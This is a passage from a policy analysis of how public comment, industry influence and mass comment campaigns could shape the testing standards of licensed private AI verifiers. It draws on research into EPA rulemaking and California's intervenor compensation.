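Wagner developed the argument from EPA's pollution rules, where the science is dense and the benefits are spread thinly over the public. Verifier standards have both features. AI tools may help people read long filings, but they also make such filings easier to produce. Wagner proposes, among other things, that judges defer more to an agency when all the affected sides have engaged vigorously, which would give the agency a reason to keep the weaker sides involved. That remedy assumes a court will review the standard.

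### Drafts that settle early

Even a well-funded group may comment too late to have much influence. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to the "logical outgrowth" doctrine, under which a major change to a proposal could require a second round of comments. To avoid that, the agency tries to get the proposal right the first time by consulting the people who have the data, mostly in the regulated industry. By the time the public sees a draft, the staff have already made many of their compromises. The courts meant the doctrine to protect commenters, but it causes much of the real discussion to happen before most of them are involved.

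Unless a statute imposed the same doctrine, a private verifier would escape the legal part of this problem. It could rewrite its draft completely after reading the comments and use the new version the next day. But it would have commercial reasons to settle on a design early. It would probably develop its test on real models, with help from developers who might become clients. By the time it published a draft, it might have paid for the software and told those developers roughly what score to expect. Commenters would have a better chance of influencing the test if the verifier had to consult them before designing it.

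### Outcomes for the public, methods for experts

Supporters of licensed verifiers would avoid much of this trouble by not asking the public about methods. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an explainer on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, sets out the division of labour. Government sets the outcomes "based on democratic feedback from the public", and licensed verifiers develop the technical criteria for deciding whether a company has met them. Fathom, an organisation that has spent two years developing this model, makes a similar case in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026). The reasoning goes roughly like this:

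1. Most people can say which harms they want to prevent, and how much they would give up to prevent them.
2. Few people can design a good test of an AI model.
3. Once the government has fixed the outcome, the choice of method is technical and doesn't affect how much protection people get.
4. So the public should comment on outcomes, and experts should choose the methods.

This approach has clear advantages. A parent doesn't need $200,000, or any knowledge of how to sample conversations, to say that a school chatbot should almost never encourage self-harm. Verifiers could also update their tests without waiting for a new rule. Fathom, too, wants the outcomes set by government to have some substance. It criticises an OpenAI proposal under which officials would set only the audit methodology, because that would leave "safe enough" undefined.

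The argument is weakest in claiming that methods don't affect protection. Fathom describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as separate entities, but in the explainer's version the tester also writes the passing criteria. If those criteria involve more than technical judgement, the tester is setting part of the standard.

### Value judgements inside a threshold

*The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) showed how much a regulation can depend on the choice of method. Suppose the public has already decided that formaldehyde in drinking water should cause cancer in no more than one person in a million, and scientists have results from animals that received high doses. To turn these results into a legal limit, officials still have to decide whether to count all tumours or only malignant ones, which curve to use to estimate the effect of low doses, and how much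 more sensitive people are than mice.

Scientific evidence narrows these choices but can't settle them, because the experiments that would settle them are unethical or impractical. Researchers can't feed people formaldehyde to study its effects. To show directly that a chemical harms fewer than one animal in a million, they would have to keep six million rodents for 18 to 24 months.

When experts estimated the risk of the chemical perchloroethylene using two values for each of three choices of method, their estimates varied by a factor of 35,000. Even if the public wins the argument about the outcome, the choice of method could therefore remove most of the protection.

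Wagner uses the term "science charade" for agencies' practice of presenting these policy choices as if science had settled them. This protects officials from political blame and reduces the number of commenters, since only people who know the jargon can object. Interest groups usually go along with it and argue over the data instead of the underlying values. Ordinary citizens do badly in such arguments. Wagner cites interviews at Minnesota's environmental agency in which 48 per cent of staff considered industry's data reasonably accurate, and 3 per cent said the same of citizens' data.

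A verifier would face similar choices. Suppose the government, after public comment, decides that a school chatbot may give dangerous advice about self-harm in no more than one in 1,000 relevant conversations. A model that fails three times in 1,000 on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the verifier would need about 3,000 conversations with no failures. The verifier can calculate how many conversations a given level of confidence requires, but it would still have to judge how confident to be before children use the product.

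Extra test conversations cost much less than extra rodents, so a verifier can run more tests than a toxicologist and be more certain of the results. However, the test users will probably be adults playing a part, or other AI models, because testing on suicidal fourteen-year-olds would be unethical. Somebody has to decide how much safety margin to leave for the difference between these test users and real children.

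Supporters of the division of labour can reply that the verifier should separate these judgements and put them to the public as well. Wagner reports that most, but not all, scholars of the subject think science and policy are separable at some level, and proposes that agencies should have to separate them and courts should check the result. A verifier could publish a short list of the choices the evidence left open, with the consequences of each. One entry might explain that four of the five models tested would pass if the verifier required 95 per cent confidence, and all five would pass at 80 per cent. A parent could respond to that without any training in statistics.

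This is a good reply, but someone has to write the list of judgements inside a technical method. Often only experts can spot them, and the verifier's own experts may prefer to leave out the awkward ones. Opening the whole method to hostile comment might not help either. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, warned that contests between interest groups over scientific quality further blur the line between policy and science. It would probably work better to have disinterested scientists check the list and then ask the public about the choices on it.

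A legislature could also define the required outcome more clearly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *If Not Science, Then What* argues that legal phrases such as "unreasonable risk" encourage officials to claim that science made the decision for them. The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels" of mitigation could have the same effect. The Center instead proposes standards based on available technology. An AI equivalent might require developers to match the best safeguards that any competitor uses. According to Wagner's 1995 article, technology-based standards for toxic chemicals came out about three times as fast as science-based ones. Such standards are also easier for outsiders to discuss, but the best available safeguards might still be inadequate.

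### When the drafter is private

Most of these theories assume that a government agency writes the rule. A private verifier has no general duty to answer commenters. A legislature could make answering a condition of the licence, but the licensing official would normally have to enforce it. Officials would rarely revoke a licence over one ignored comment, because the penalty is so drastic. Commenters would need a new right to sue the verifier themselves.

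A better rule would require the licensing official to take comments on the verifier's standard and answer the significant ones before approving it. Courts already review agencies' reasons, so commenters with standing could then sue over a bad answer. But the official would be defending a document someone else wrote, and might have to rely on the verifier to explain it.

Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints, also works less well on a private drafter. Legislators can cut an agency's budget or question its head at a hearing. A verifier's income may come from the developers it assesses, so legislators who heard a complaint would have to press it through the licensing official.

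Competition makes commenting harder still, because each verifier would have its own standard and collect its own comments. Suppose a developer can choose among five verifiers, all with lax drafts. The nurses' union now needs five comments, which cost $1 million if it can't reuse any of its work. If each comment has a 30 per cent chance of winning a stricter threshold, the union would spend $200,000 for an expected public benefit of $15 million when there is only one verifier. But when there are five, the developer can pick any that stays lax, so the public benefits only if all five tighten their standards. The chance of that is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 per cent, which reduces the expected benefit to roughly $120,000.

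The problem is smaller than those numbers suggest. An argument that persuades one verifier would probably persuade others, and the union could reuse most of its research. Schools and insurers might also insist on the strictest verifier, producing the hoped-for "race to the top" described in the Minnesota explainer. This is plausible when the customer bears the risk, but much less so when the risk is that a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, because the customer then has little reason to pay more for a stricter test.

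Fathom seems to recognise this. It thinks a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally than the mandatory verification it wants for catastrophic risks, and notes that Anthropic's proposed framework includes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, is more worried. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

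If the government set a minimum threshold for every verifier, developers would gain nothing by looking for a verifier with a lower one, and the union could make its case once. But setting that minimum would bring back the slow rulemaking that licensed verifiers were supposed to avoid. The government could probably set minimums only for the few thresholds where a lax choice would be most dangerous.

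## Studies of who comments and whose requests change rules

If the theories of collective action and information capture are right, regulated firms should submit most of the comments on technical rules and win most of the changes. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, usually by comparing a proposed rule, the comments on it and the final version. They largely agree that businesses comment most, but disagree more about whether businesses get better results and how many changes any comments cause.

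All of these studies concern government agencies, and a private verifier with no duty to answer comments would have less reason to listen.

### Early studies of business influence

Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, compared the requests in comments on a small set of federal rules (eight, by Wagner and colleagues' count) with the changes agencies made. Far more businesses than public interest groups commented, but Golden found no clear sign that agencies favoured businesses. Agencies mostly resisted major changes. When they did change something, they tended to side with commenters who had supported the proposal.

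This could mean that the agencies resisted industry, or that they had settled their drafts with industry beforehand and had little left to change, but eight rules are too few to tell which.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, used a larger sample of less prominent rules, ten from each of four agencies, with almost 1,700 comments between 1994 and 2001. Coders recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Businesses sent 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 per cent. Final rules tended to move towards what businesses wanted, but not what other commenters wanted.

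These rules drew only about 42 comments each, and most verifier standards would probably attract as little attention. The method's main weakness is that it gives each rule a single overall direction, such as stronger or weaker. A rule that tightens one crucial limit and relaxes ten reporting duties could count as weaker, even if the people it protects are safer.

### EPA's air-toxics rules

The closest match to a verifier standard is a set of 90 rules that EPA issued from 1994 to 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from large industrial sources. Each rule covered one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. EPA had to find the cleanest plants in the industry and base numerical limits for the rest on their performance. Much of the data it needed belonged to the companies it was regulating. The rules affected public health, but major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90.

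Wagner and colleagues chose these rules partly because people generally regard EPA as hard to capture through job offers or friendships. Any tilt towards industry would therefore more likely come from the process itself. Law students used each docket's index to record who had contacted EPA and when. To measure influence, they read EPA's published replies to the most significant comments and noted whether each request would have weakened or strengthened the rule, and whether EPA agreed to it.

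| | Industry | State regulators | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Share of comments on the proposal | 81% | about 8% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 80% | 48% |

The imbalance was largest before the public saw a draft. EPA spent about four years preparing each proposal and then usually took comments for 60 to 90 days. Besides the informal letters, calls and meetings in the table, it had another 86 written exchanges per rule with companies it had formally asked for information. The counts are incomplete because EPA did not have to log early contacts, but former staff told the researchers that who made a contact did not affect whether EPA logged it.

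Some companies did more than supply data. One corporate official told the political scientist Cary Coglianese about a nine-month project to write a regulation for EPA. The 300-page draft included a preamble and technical data, and it reached EPA before the agency had really started work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". A developer that has already built its own test for dangerous capabilities could do the same for a verifier, which might welcome the help.

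When comments arrived, they often led to changes. For each rule, EPA discussed about 22 significant issues and made about 13 changes in response. About 83 per cent of the changes weakened the rule, and fewer than a fifth concerned only paperwork or compliance deadlines. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule, but more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The number of weakening changes also rose with the number of industry comments, with a correlation of 0.56, but this can't show that the comments caused the changes. A long and contentious rule would attract more comments from everybody and give EPA more to change. The number of changes favouring industry also rose with the number of public interest comments, which the researchers attribute to industry commenting more when public interest groups do.

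The findings also warrant caution because EPA's replies generally didn't name the commenter, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public interest groups. The student coders often disagreed. On changes that favoured public interest groups, their reliability score was 0.36, far below the 0.75 the researchers wanted. The coding also couldn't distinguish small concessions from large ones.

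EPA may also have had a legal reason to prefer changes that weakened its proposed rules. Under the "logical outgrowth" doctrine, a court can order a second round of comments if the public couldn't have anticipated a change, and deleting a requirement is less likely to surprise people than adding one. A verifier that isn't subject to this doctrine wouldn't have this particular bias.

Even with these problems, the difference in participation is too large to dismiss. It also doesn't seem to depend on having a pro-business president. The researchers found few significant differences between the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations, and Clinton's EPA was, if anything, more likely to weaken rules after industry comments.

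Public interest groups were more active in court. EPA issued 73 per cent of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, probably because environmental groups had sued over missed dates. Such suits are cheap and easy to win, since the groups only have to show that the law set a deadline and EPA missed it. Environmental groups also challenged the rules themselves, and won five of the six cases that courts decided.

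A group usually has to comment before it can sue. In 2004, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear several objections to one of EPA's air-toxics rules because the groups raising them had not filed written comments. No public interest group commented on about half of the 90 rules, so most of those rules were fairly safe from a lawsuit by such a group. A comment that changes nothing can still be worth filing because it preserves the option to sue, but only if a court can review the result. With a private verifier, court review may not be available.

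State regulators may be more dependable allies than their number of comments suggests. In a subsample of 35 rules, states that took a clear position mostly asked for more protection, although they often disagreed with each other. States also commented more on expensive rules, but public interest groups did not. If legislators opened verifier standards to comment, state attorneys general and health departments could afford to read at least some of them, because their funding doesn't depend on donors knowing about the subject.

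### Influence before and after the comment period

E. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, wrote that notice-and-comment is to public participation "as Japanese Kabuki theatre is to human passions". He meant that the real discussion happens elsewhere, in meetings with trade associations and other groups, or when officials test ideas in speeches.

Publicity doesn't necessarily balance these early discussions. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) examined the preparation of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Although the rule was famous and agencies had published logs of their meetings about it, banks, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for most of those meetings. Members of the public sent thousands of letters, but most were copies of a single form letter and did not address the details the bankers were discussing.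 Krawiec's counts show who had access, but not how much that access changed the rule.

Lobbyists get another chance to influence a rule when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that had gone through this review. Rules were more likely to change when outside groups lobbied the office, even if only businesses lobbied, but not if only public interest groups did. Wagner and colleagues cite another researcher's finding that 56 per cent of the office's meetings on rules were only with industry, compared with 10 per cent only with public interest groups.

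Lobbyists probably choose rules they have some hope of changing, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is. The air-toxics rules show little sign of White House influence. Those with large economic costs, which a White House office normally reviews, were no more likely than the others to be weaker after the comment period.

Rules also change after they are final. EPA revised 70 per cent of the air-toxics rules at least once, and it did not put most of these revisions out for comment. Companies can also reopen a rule by suing and then negotiating a settlement. Coglianese followed one EPA rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, only three of which went to court. Two environmental groups that had won important points during the rulemaking didn't join the litigation, and it undercut those gains.

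Verifiers will need to update their tests often, so commenters could similarly lose changes they had won. Suppose the hospital biosafety officers persuade a verifier to include trained participants in its biological-risk test. A year later, the verifier replaces the test with a cheaper one that uses only novices. Unless the verifier also puts the update out for comment, the officers may not find out until they see a report.

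Wagner and colleagues suggest requiring agencies to record their contacts with interest groups before the proposal and after the final rule. Licensing officials could ask verifiers for the same kind of record. Keeping it would take little effort, and commenters could learn from it whether a developer had helped design the test it was about to take.

### How often comments change the text

Agencies make changes in response to a sizeable share of comments, but many of the changes are small. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with a large economic impact, where officials might be expected to pay more attention. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests only for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy.

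In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Love studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. To distinguish comments that agencies merely acknowledged from those that influenced a rule, Love checked whether the binding text changed. It did not change for about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments. Tran and colleagues report that agencies often cited comments they had rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, which are probably the most likely to sue.

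This is a serious problem for anyone counting citations, because a large trade association could appear influential even if the agency refused most of its requests. But a low rate of change isn't necessarily bad. If a trade association asks for an exemption that would leave people unprotected, the agency should acknowledge the request and reject it. Love's result mainly shows that a verifier could satisfy a duty to respond while keeping most of its control over its standard.

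*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on rules, includes a more detailed comparison. Its researchers took 1,000 cases in which they had matched a comment to a provision in the proposed and final rules, and had a language model classify what happened:

- In 13.8 per cent, the final rule adopted specific wording from the comment.
- In 15.8 per cent, it addressed the commenter's concern in the agency's own words.
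- In 35.0 per cent, it covered the same topic but showed no evidence of influence.
- In 35.4 per cent, the agency rejected the suggestion.

A person checked 51 of the cases that the model had labelled as adopted wording and confirmed 80 per cent of them. The agency therefore responded in some way in a little under 30 per cent of the sampled cases, a respectable rate if the changes mattered. The sample leaves out comments too vague to match to any provision, so the rate for all comments would presumably be lower.

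*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) reports the least encouraging numbers. Fan and Yao broke 36 EPA rulemakings into individual obligations, such as a deadline, a threshold or a duty to report. They used language models to extract the obligations and match them to 70,075 comments from dockets between 2010 and 2022, then compared the proposed and final text. Their main findings cover 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of the rulemakings.

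Commenters addressed 684 of these obligations, or 5.6 per cent. EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest. The difference was smaller when comparing obligations within the same rulemaking, and could have been due to chance. Heavily discussed obligations may therefore have changed more often because they belonged to rules that were changing a lot anyway. The figures also imply that at least nine-tenths of all revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed.

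Commenters' positions made no clear difference either. EPA revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed, and 68.3 per cent of those that at least one supported. If agencies simply counted votes, EPA should have revised a much larger share of the opposed obligations. The comparison is rough because some obligations had both supporters and opponents.

Fan and Yao probably missed many of the comments most likely to matter. More than half of the comments in EPA's dockets consist only of an attachment, which is how many organisations send their detailed technical arguments. The researchers recovered the text of 1,634 attachments, and the other 68,441 comments in their sample were typed or pasted into the website. A trade association's 80-page submission could discuss dozens of obligations and be missing from the sample. The true share of obligations that commenters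 ignored is therefore probably lower than the 94 per cent reported.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Better data would help with missing attachments, but it wouldn't show what an agency would have done without the comments. Suppose a verifier is designing a biological-risk test and privately wants to fail any model that raises novices' task completion by more than 5 percentage points. It expects developers to complain, so it proposes a limit of 3. They do complain, and the verifier raises the limit to 5. A researcher would record a victory for industry, even though the verifier got the limit it originally wanted.

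Suppose that developers persuade the verifier to move from 5 to 8 before it publishes anything. The verifier then proposes 8, hears some objections from biosafety officers and adopts 8. The researcher would record no industry influence, because the docket doesn't show that the developers changed the number.

Wagner and colleagues considered whether EPA had deliberately proposed stricter rules than it wanted so that it could make concessions later, and found this unlikely. A court examines each objection separately, so EPA gets no credit for concessions it has already made to industry. EPA also couldn't easily predict how many objections it would face. And if strict proposals had left enough room for concessions, environmental groups probably wouldn't have won five of the six cases that courts decided. This argument is fairly good for EPA but weaker for a verifier that faces no court review,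 which could make its first draft too strict at little risk.

Who chooses to comment also affects the results. In Fan and Yao's sample, 59.5 per cent of comments expressed opposition and 25.8 per cent support. People who are happy with a proposal often stay quiet. If an agency proposes a strict rule, industry has more to complain about, and almost any compromise will look like a concession to industry. A lax proposal would bring more complaints from the other side.

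Researchers also have to decide what counts as a change. If commenters ask for ten clarifications and ten policy changes, and the agency agrees to eight clarifications and one policy change, its overall response rate is 45 per cent. That figure overstates how willing the agency was to change policy. If businesses made most of the requests for clarification and patients made most of the requests for policy changes, the agency would also appear to favour business, when it might only have favoured requests that were easy to grant.

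Software also has trouble with this distinction. Fan and Yao at first used a program that compared the wording of proposed and final obligations, and it classified 58 heavily discussed obligations as having only editorial changes. When they read the texts themselves, they put only 15 in that category. Most of the other changes would have altered what a company had to do. Replacing "5" with "8" in a long sentence barely changes the wording, but it can determine whether a model passes.

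Estimates of how much of a proposed rule survives depend heavily on the method. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that researchers should track individual commands rather than whole documents. Fan and Yao do this too, but they classify 46.4 per cent of obligations as unchanged and another 20.7 per cent as only edited. Their estimate of substantive changes rose from 27.4 per cent to 61.8 per cent when they required an obligation to stay in the same numbered section, because EPA often renumbers sections without changing what they require.

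Verifier standards might be easier to study because many of the important choices are numbers. A verifier could publish its first internal draft, its public draft and its final standard, with a list of the thresholds in each. Outsiders could then see whether a limit moved before or after the comment period, but they would still have to work out why.

### When other commenters succeed

Some evidence suggests that money matters less than the business studies imply. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), described a study of coalitions that signed joint comments on about 350 rules from about 90 federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar measured how much language the comments shared with the final rules, controlling for other factors. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had significantly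 more influence, but coalitions with more resources or with business members did not.

This favors public interest groups with unusual allies. If a nurses' union wants a verifier to test medical chatbots in long conversations, it might do better to comment jointly with a malpractice insurer than with three other unions. The insurer would bring data on claims, and the verifier would find it harder to dismiss the request as self-serving.

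But the study doesn't rule out a business advantage. It covered only coalitions, and Dwidar noted that businesses rarely commented as part of one. A company that commented on its own wouldn't appear in the comparison. Diverse coalitions may also form around requests that were likely to succeed anyway, since the members first have to agree on what to ask for. Measuring influence by shared wording also misses some of it. In the *DOCKET* sample, agencies used their own words in more than half of the cases where they responded to a comment.

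The quality of a comment seems to make some difference. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments by members of Congress on rules the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed from 2010 to 2022. The commission responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members. Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations in the final rules, so Love's warning applies.

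Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Libgober and Rashin's *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* examined comments on high-stakes financial rules. According to Fan and Yao's summary, most offered information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. But commenters don't need to state a threat that everyone understands. If comments influence rules mainly through the information they provide, they could help even with a private verifier that nobody can sue.

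Producing that information is expensive. Libgober and Rashin note that organisations can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a professional comment. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined 182 rulemakings and found that tribal governments and community groups living with pollution were among the organisations least likely to win the substantive changes they wanted. These groups may know more than anyone about conditions near a plant, but they need money and training to turn that knowledge into a proposed change to a regulation.

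Political allies don't reliably help the weaker side. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but those members disproportionately supported business-led coalitions.

Agencies also have their own aims, and may make commenting harder in order to protect them. Rachel Augustine Potter, in the Niskanen Center interview, reported that agencies write longer and less readable rules when interest groups are watching closely and courts are likely to hear a challenge. The aim is to make the rules harder to oppose. An agency might do this to protect a good public health rule from an industry lobby, but a 300-page rule would also keep a patients' group from commenting. A verifier could do the same to protect a strict test or a weak one.

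### Whether paid representation would help

If lack of money keeps useful commenters away, someone could pay them. California has done this at its Public Utilities Commission since the 1980s through "intervenor compensation". The commission regulates privately owned electricity and gas companies, and its decisions affect the bills of millions of households.

A group that represents customers can claim reasonable fees for its lawyers and experts if it made a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision, meaning that the commission adopted at least part of one of its arguments or recommendations. The group must also show that taking part without compensation would have caused it significant financial hardship. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

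This solves the collection problem in Olson's theory, because the utility can add each customer's few cents to the bill. A similar scheme for AI could charge verifiers a fee for each assessment. They would pass most of it on to developers, who could easily afford it.

The air-toxics figures give a rough idea of what more balanced comments might achieve. EPA made about 13 changes per rule, about 11 weakening it and 2 strengthening it. Given EPA's rejection rates, the 22 significant issues must have included about 16 requests to weaken the rule and 6 to strengthen it. If funding had brought the two sides level, at 11 requests each, and EPA had accepted the same share of each side's requests as before, it would have made about 7 weakening changes and 4 strengthening ones. The share of changes that weakened the rule would have fallen from 83 to about 64 per cent.

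That would be a large but incomplete improvement. The calculation assumes that the extra requests would have been as persuasive as the existing ones, and it relies on coding that was sometimes unreliable. It also weights every change equally. If industry won its biggest concessions during the four years before the proposal, funding comments alone would have left those concessions in place.

California's scheme is also an imperfect test, because an award shows that the commission adopted something a group had argued for, but the commission might have reached the same conclusion alone. Groups also have more tools there than in an ordinary comment period, since in major rate cases they can demand documents from the utility, present expert witnesses and cross-examine the utility's own. A nurses' union that could only send a written comment on a verifier's draft would get less for the same money.

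Paying only for success also puts the financial risk on commenters. If the union spends $200,000 on a comment with a 30 per cent chance of full compensation, it will recover $60,000 on average, and it has to find the whole $200,000 first. An established group can spread that risk over many cases, but a new parents' group probably can't. Both also have an incentive to make modest requests that the decision-maker is likely to accept, even if the verifier's whole approach is wrong.

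The licensing official would be a better judge than the verifier of whether a contribution was substantial, because the verifier would be paying its critics according to how much it agreed with them. The official could also pay for a well-supported objection that the verifier had rejected without a good reason.

California also has a model that doesn't tie advocates' pay to results. Its Public Advocates Office has permanent staff who represent customers before the commission. A similar office for AI could employ people who know how to design a test and send them to meet verifiers before a draft exists. In the air-toxics rules, public interest groups averaged less than one contact per rule at that stage, so two or three meetings per rule would have been a big increase.

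## Mass comment campaigns and machine-written comments

Public interest groups that can't afford many expert comments can still run mass comment campaigns, in which thousands of supporters send an agency identical or nearly identical comments that the group has drafted. Agencies usually acknowledge these campaigns, but researchers have found little evidence that the campaigns change rules. AI has also made it easy to word each comment differently, or to write comments in the names of people who know nothing about them, which makes it harder for an agency to tell how many people the comments represent.

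### How a campaign works

A group writes a short letter, emails it to its supporters and gives them a simple way to send it to the agency under their own names. Many groups also collect ZIP codes so they can forward each letter to the signer's member of Congress.

EPA runs plagiarism-detection software on the comments it receives. It posts one representative letter from each batch, states how many copies arrived, and labels the batch a mass comment campaign. In 2014 it received more than a million comments on a proposal about which waters the Clean Water Act protects. About 90 per cent were identical letters from campaigns, leaving roughly 100,000 others.

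In Brookings' *More than spam?*, Rachel Augustine Potter counted the mass comment campaigns on 359 rules that EPA proposed from 2007 to 2014. Only 57 of the rules attracted any. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, and theirs were about twice as large on average. But industry's campaigns were more specific, with 45 per cent addressing a particular part of the proposal, compared with 25 per cent of the advocacy groups' campaigns. The advocacy groups' campaigns more often made general statements such as "I value clean air".

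Campaigns have grown since then. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the main federal site for commenting on rules. The average rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, with a small number of dockets accounting for much of the total. Technical subjects can attract campaigns too. Two recent proposals, one on how the government administers grants and one on whom the census should count, each received more than 100,000 comments, although earlier versions of the same regulations had drawn few.

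### Who is behind the letters

Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* traced millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 to the organisations that prompted them. Just 100 organisations, most of them public interest groups that lobby together, mobilised over 80 per cent of the comments. "Astroturf" campaigns, in which an industry fakes public support, were rare and almost always responded to a large public interest campaign.

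Judge-Lord compares most comments to petition signatures. The signer usually adds no new facts but supports a demand that a group's lawyers are making at length elsewhere in the docket. For the 2014 water rule, the Natural Resources Defense Council filed a 69-page technical comment on behalf of several groups, and the wider coalition collected about 944,000 letters. Since those letters work like signatures, it makes little sense to ask whether any single one persuaded EPA.

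The signatures aren't a fair sample of public opinion, however. Most commenters supported proposals under President Obama and opposed those under President Trump, which reflects the politics of the groups that recruited them. Groups also use campaigns to find donors and to show members that they are active, so a campaign may be worth running even if the agency ignores it.

### Whether campaigns change rules

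*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. EPA cited campaigns in its published responses, but at lower rates than other comments. Its final rules generally didn't make the changes commenters wanted, especially when the request came from a campaign. Balla and colleagues conclude that legal duties outweigh political pressure, because an agency has to answer relevant points and campaign letters generally contain few.

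An earlier version of the study, covering 21 rules from 2012 to 2016, shows roughly how large the gap is. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), a summary by one of the four researchers, compares 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organisations. The researchers measured influence by checking whether the final rule changed as each commenter had asked on five points, including who had to comply, how strict the standards were and when they took effect.

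| Earlier sample, 2012–2016 | Campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average references in EPA's response | 3 | 14 |
| Requested changes matched actual changes | 26% | 42% |

These gaps could exist even if EPA doesn't discount form letters. The average campaign letter had 223 words, while one consumer group's comment ran to 16 pages and gave EPA far more to refer to. The two kinds of commenter also wanted different things. Environmental groups sponsored 411 of the 691 campaigns that Prasad sorts by type of sponsor. Campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for fewer requirements or later deadlines. If EPA was more willing to weaken its proposals than to strengthen them, as it was with the air-toxics rules, the campaigns would have done worse even if EPA had read every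 letter with equal care.

Judge-Lord's more basic objection is that Balla and colleagues compare a group's form letters with comments such as those its own lawyers write, as if the two were competing. If a million people write in to support the Sierra Club's lawyers and EPA then adopts something the lawyers requested, this method does not count any influence the letters had by strengthening the lawyers' position.

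*Policy Influence* therefore examines whether whole coalitions win more often when they run campaigns. Judge-Lord's team studied 31 rules with campaigns and 45 without, and scored how far each coalition got what it wanted, from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (mostly as requested). In the main model, coalitions of private interests scored about 0.45 points higher when they ran a campaign, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Public interest coalitions scored about a point lower when they ran one. Coalitions that supported the agency's proposal scored about 1.5 points higher, a larger difference than either of those linked to campaigns.

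The coalition behind the 944,000 letters on the water rule scored 1 because it got some of the changes it wanted from EPA. On an earlier EPA rule about fine particles, a coalition of three organisations also scored 1 without running a campaign.

Campaigns could also work indirectly, by getting the attention of Congress. But Judge-Lord's evidence that legislators help a coalition is weak, because the estimated gain from each extra member of Congress in the regression is about 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

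Judge-Lord does describe one case where a campaign seems to have made a difference. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission wanted a "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing, but expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people wrote in to support the proposal, many at the urging of consumer groups. Officials later said the response had "scared off" the legislators the industry was relying on. The campaign helped the agency do what it already wanted, which is probably easier than changing an agency's mind.

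### Why the effect looks weak

Agencies may give little weight to the number of comments because the law requires them to base their decisions on reasons, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded several campaigns. In a study published by the Mercatus Center, Shapiro found that agencies writing economically important rules were no more likely to agree to a change when several commenters raised the same issue.

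Another possibility is that campaigns help, but groups run them mostly in fights they are likely to lose. Suppose that without campaigns a group would win 60 per cent of its easy fights and 20 per cent of its hard ones. It campaigns only in the hard ones, and each campaign raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. It then wins 30 per cent of the fights with campaigns and 60 per cent of those without. A researcher who compared only these two figures would wrongly conclude that campaigns reduce the group's chance of winning.

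Some evidence supports this. Judge-Lord compared the same organisations across different rules and found that the poor results of public interest campaigns came mainly from the Trump years, when these groups often had little hope of winning. Businesses have less need to impress members or donors, so they can save their campaigns for rules they expect to influence. Judge-Lord accepts in the *Conclusion* that the data can't separate the effect of a campaign from the reasons for launching it.

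Both explanations are probably partly right. The difficulty of the fight could explain much of the difference in who wins, but it can't easily explain why EPA cites form letters less than other comments, since both kinds often arrive in the same rulemaking.

If agencies discount the number of comments because of the law, a private AI verifier outside that law could give a campaign more weight, though it wouldn't have to. If groups mostly campaign when they are already losing, campaigns on a new standard, where the verifier hasn't yet taken a position, might work better than these averages suggest.

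### Numbers and questions of value

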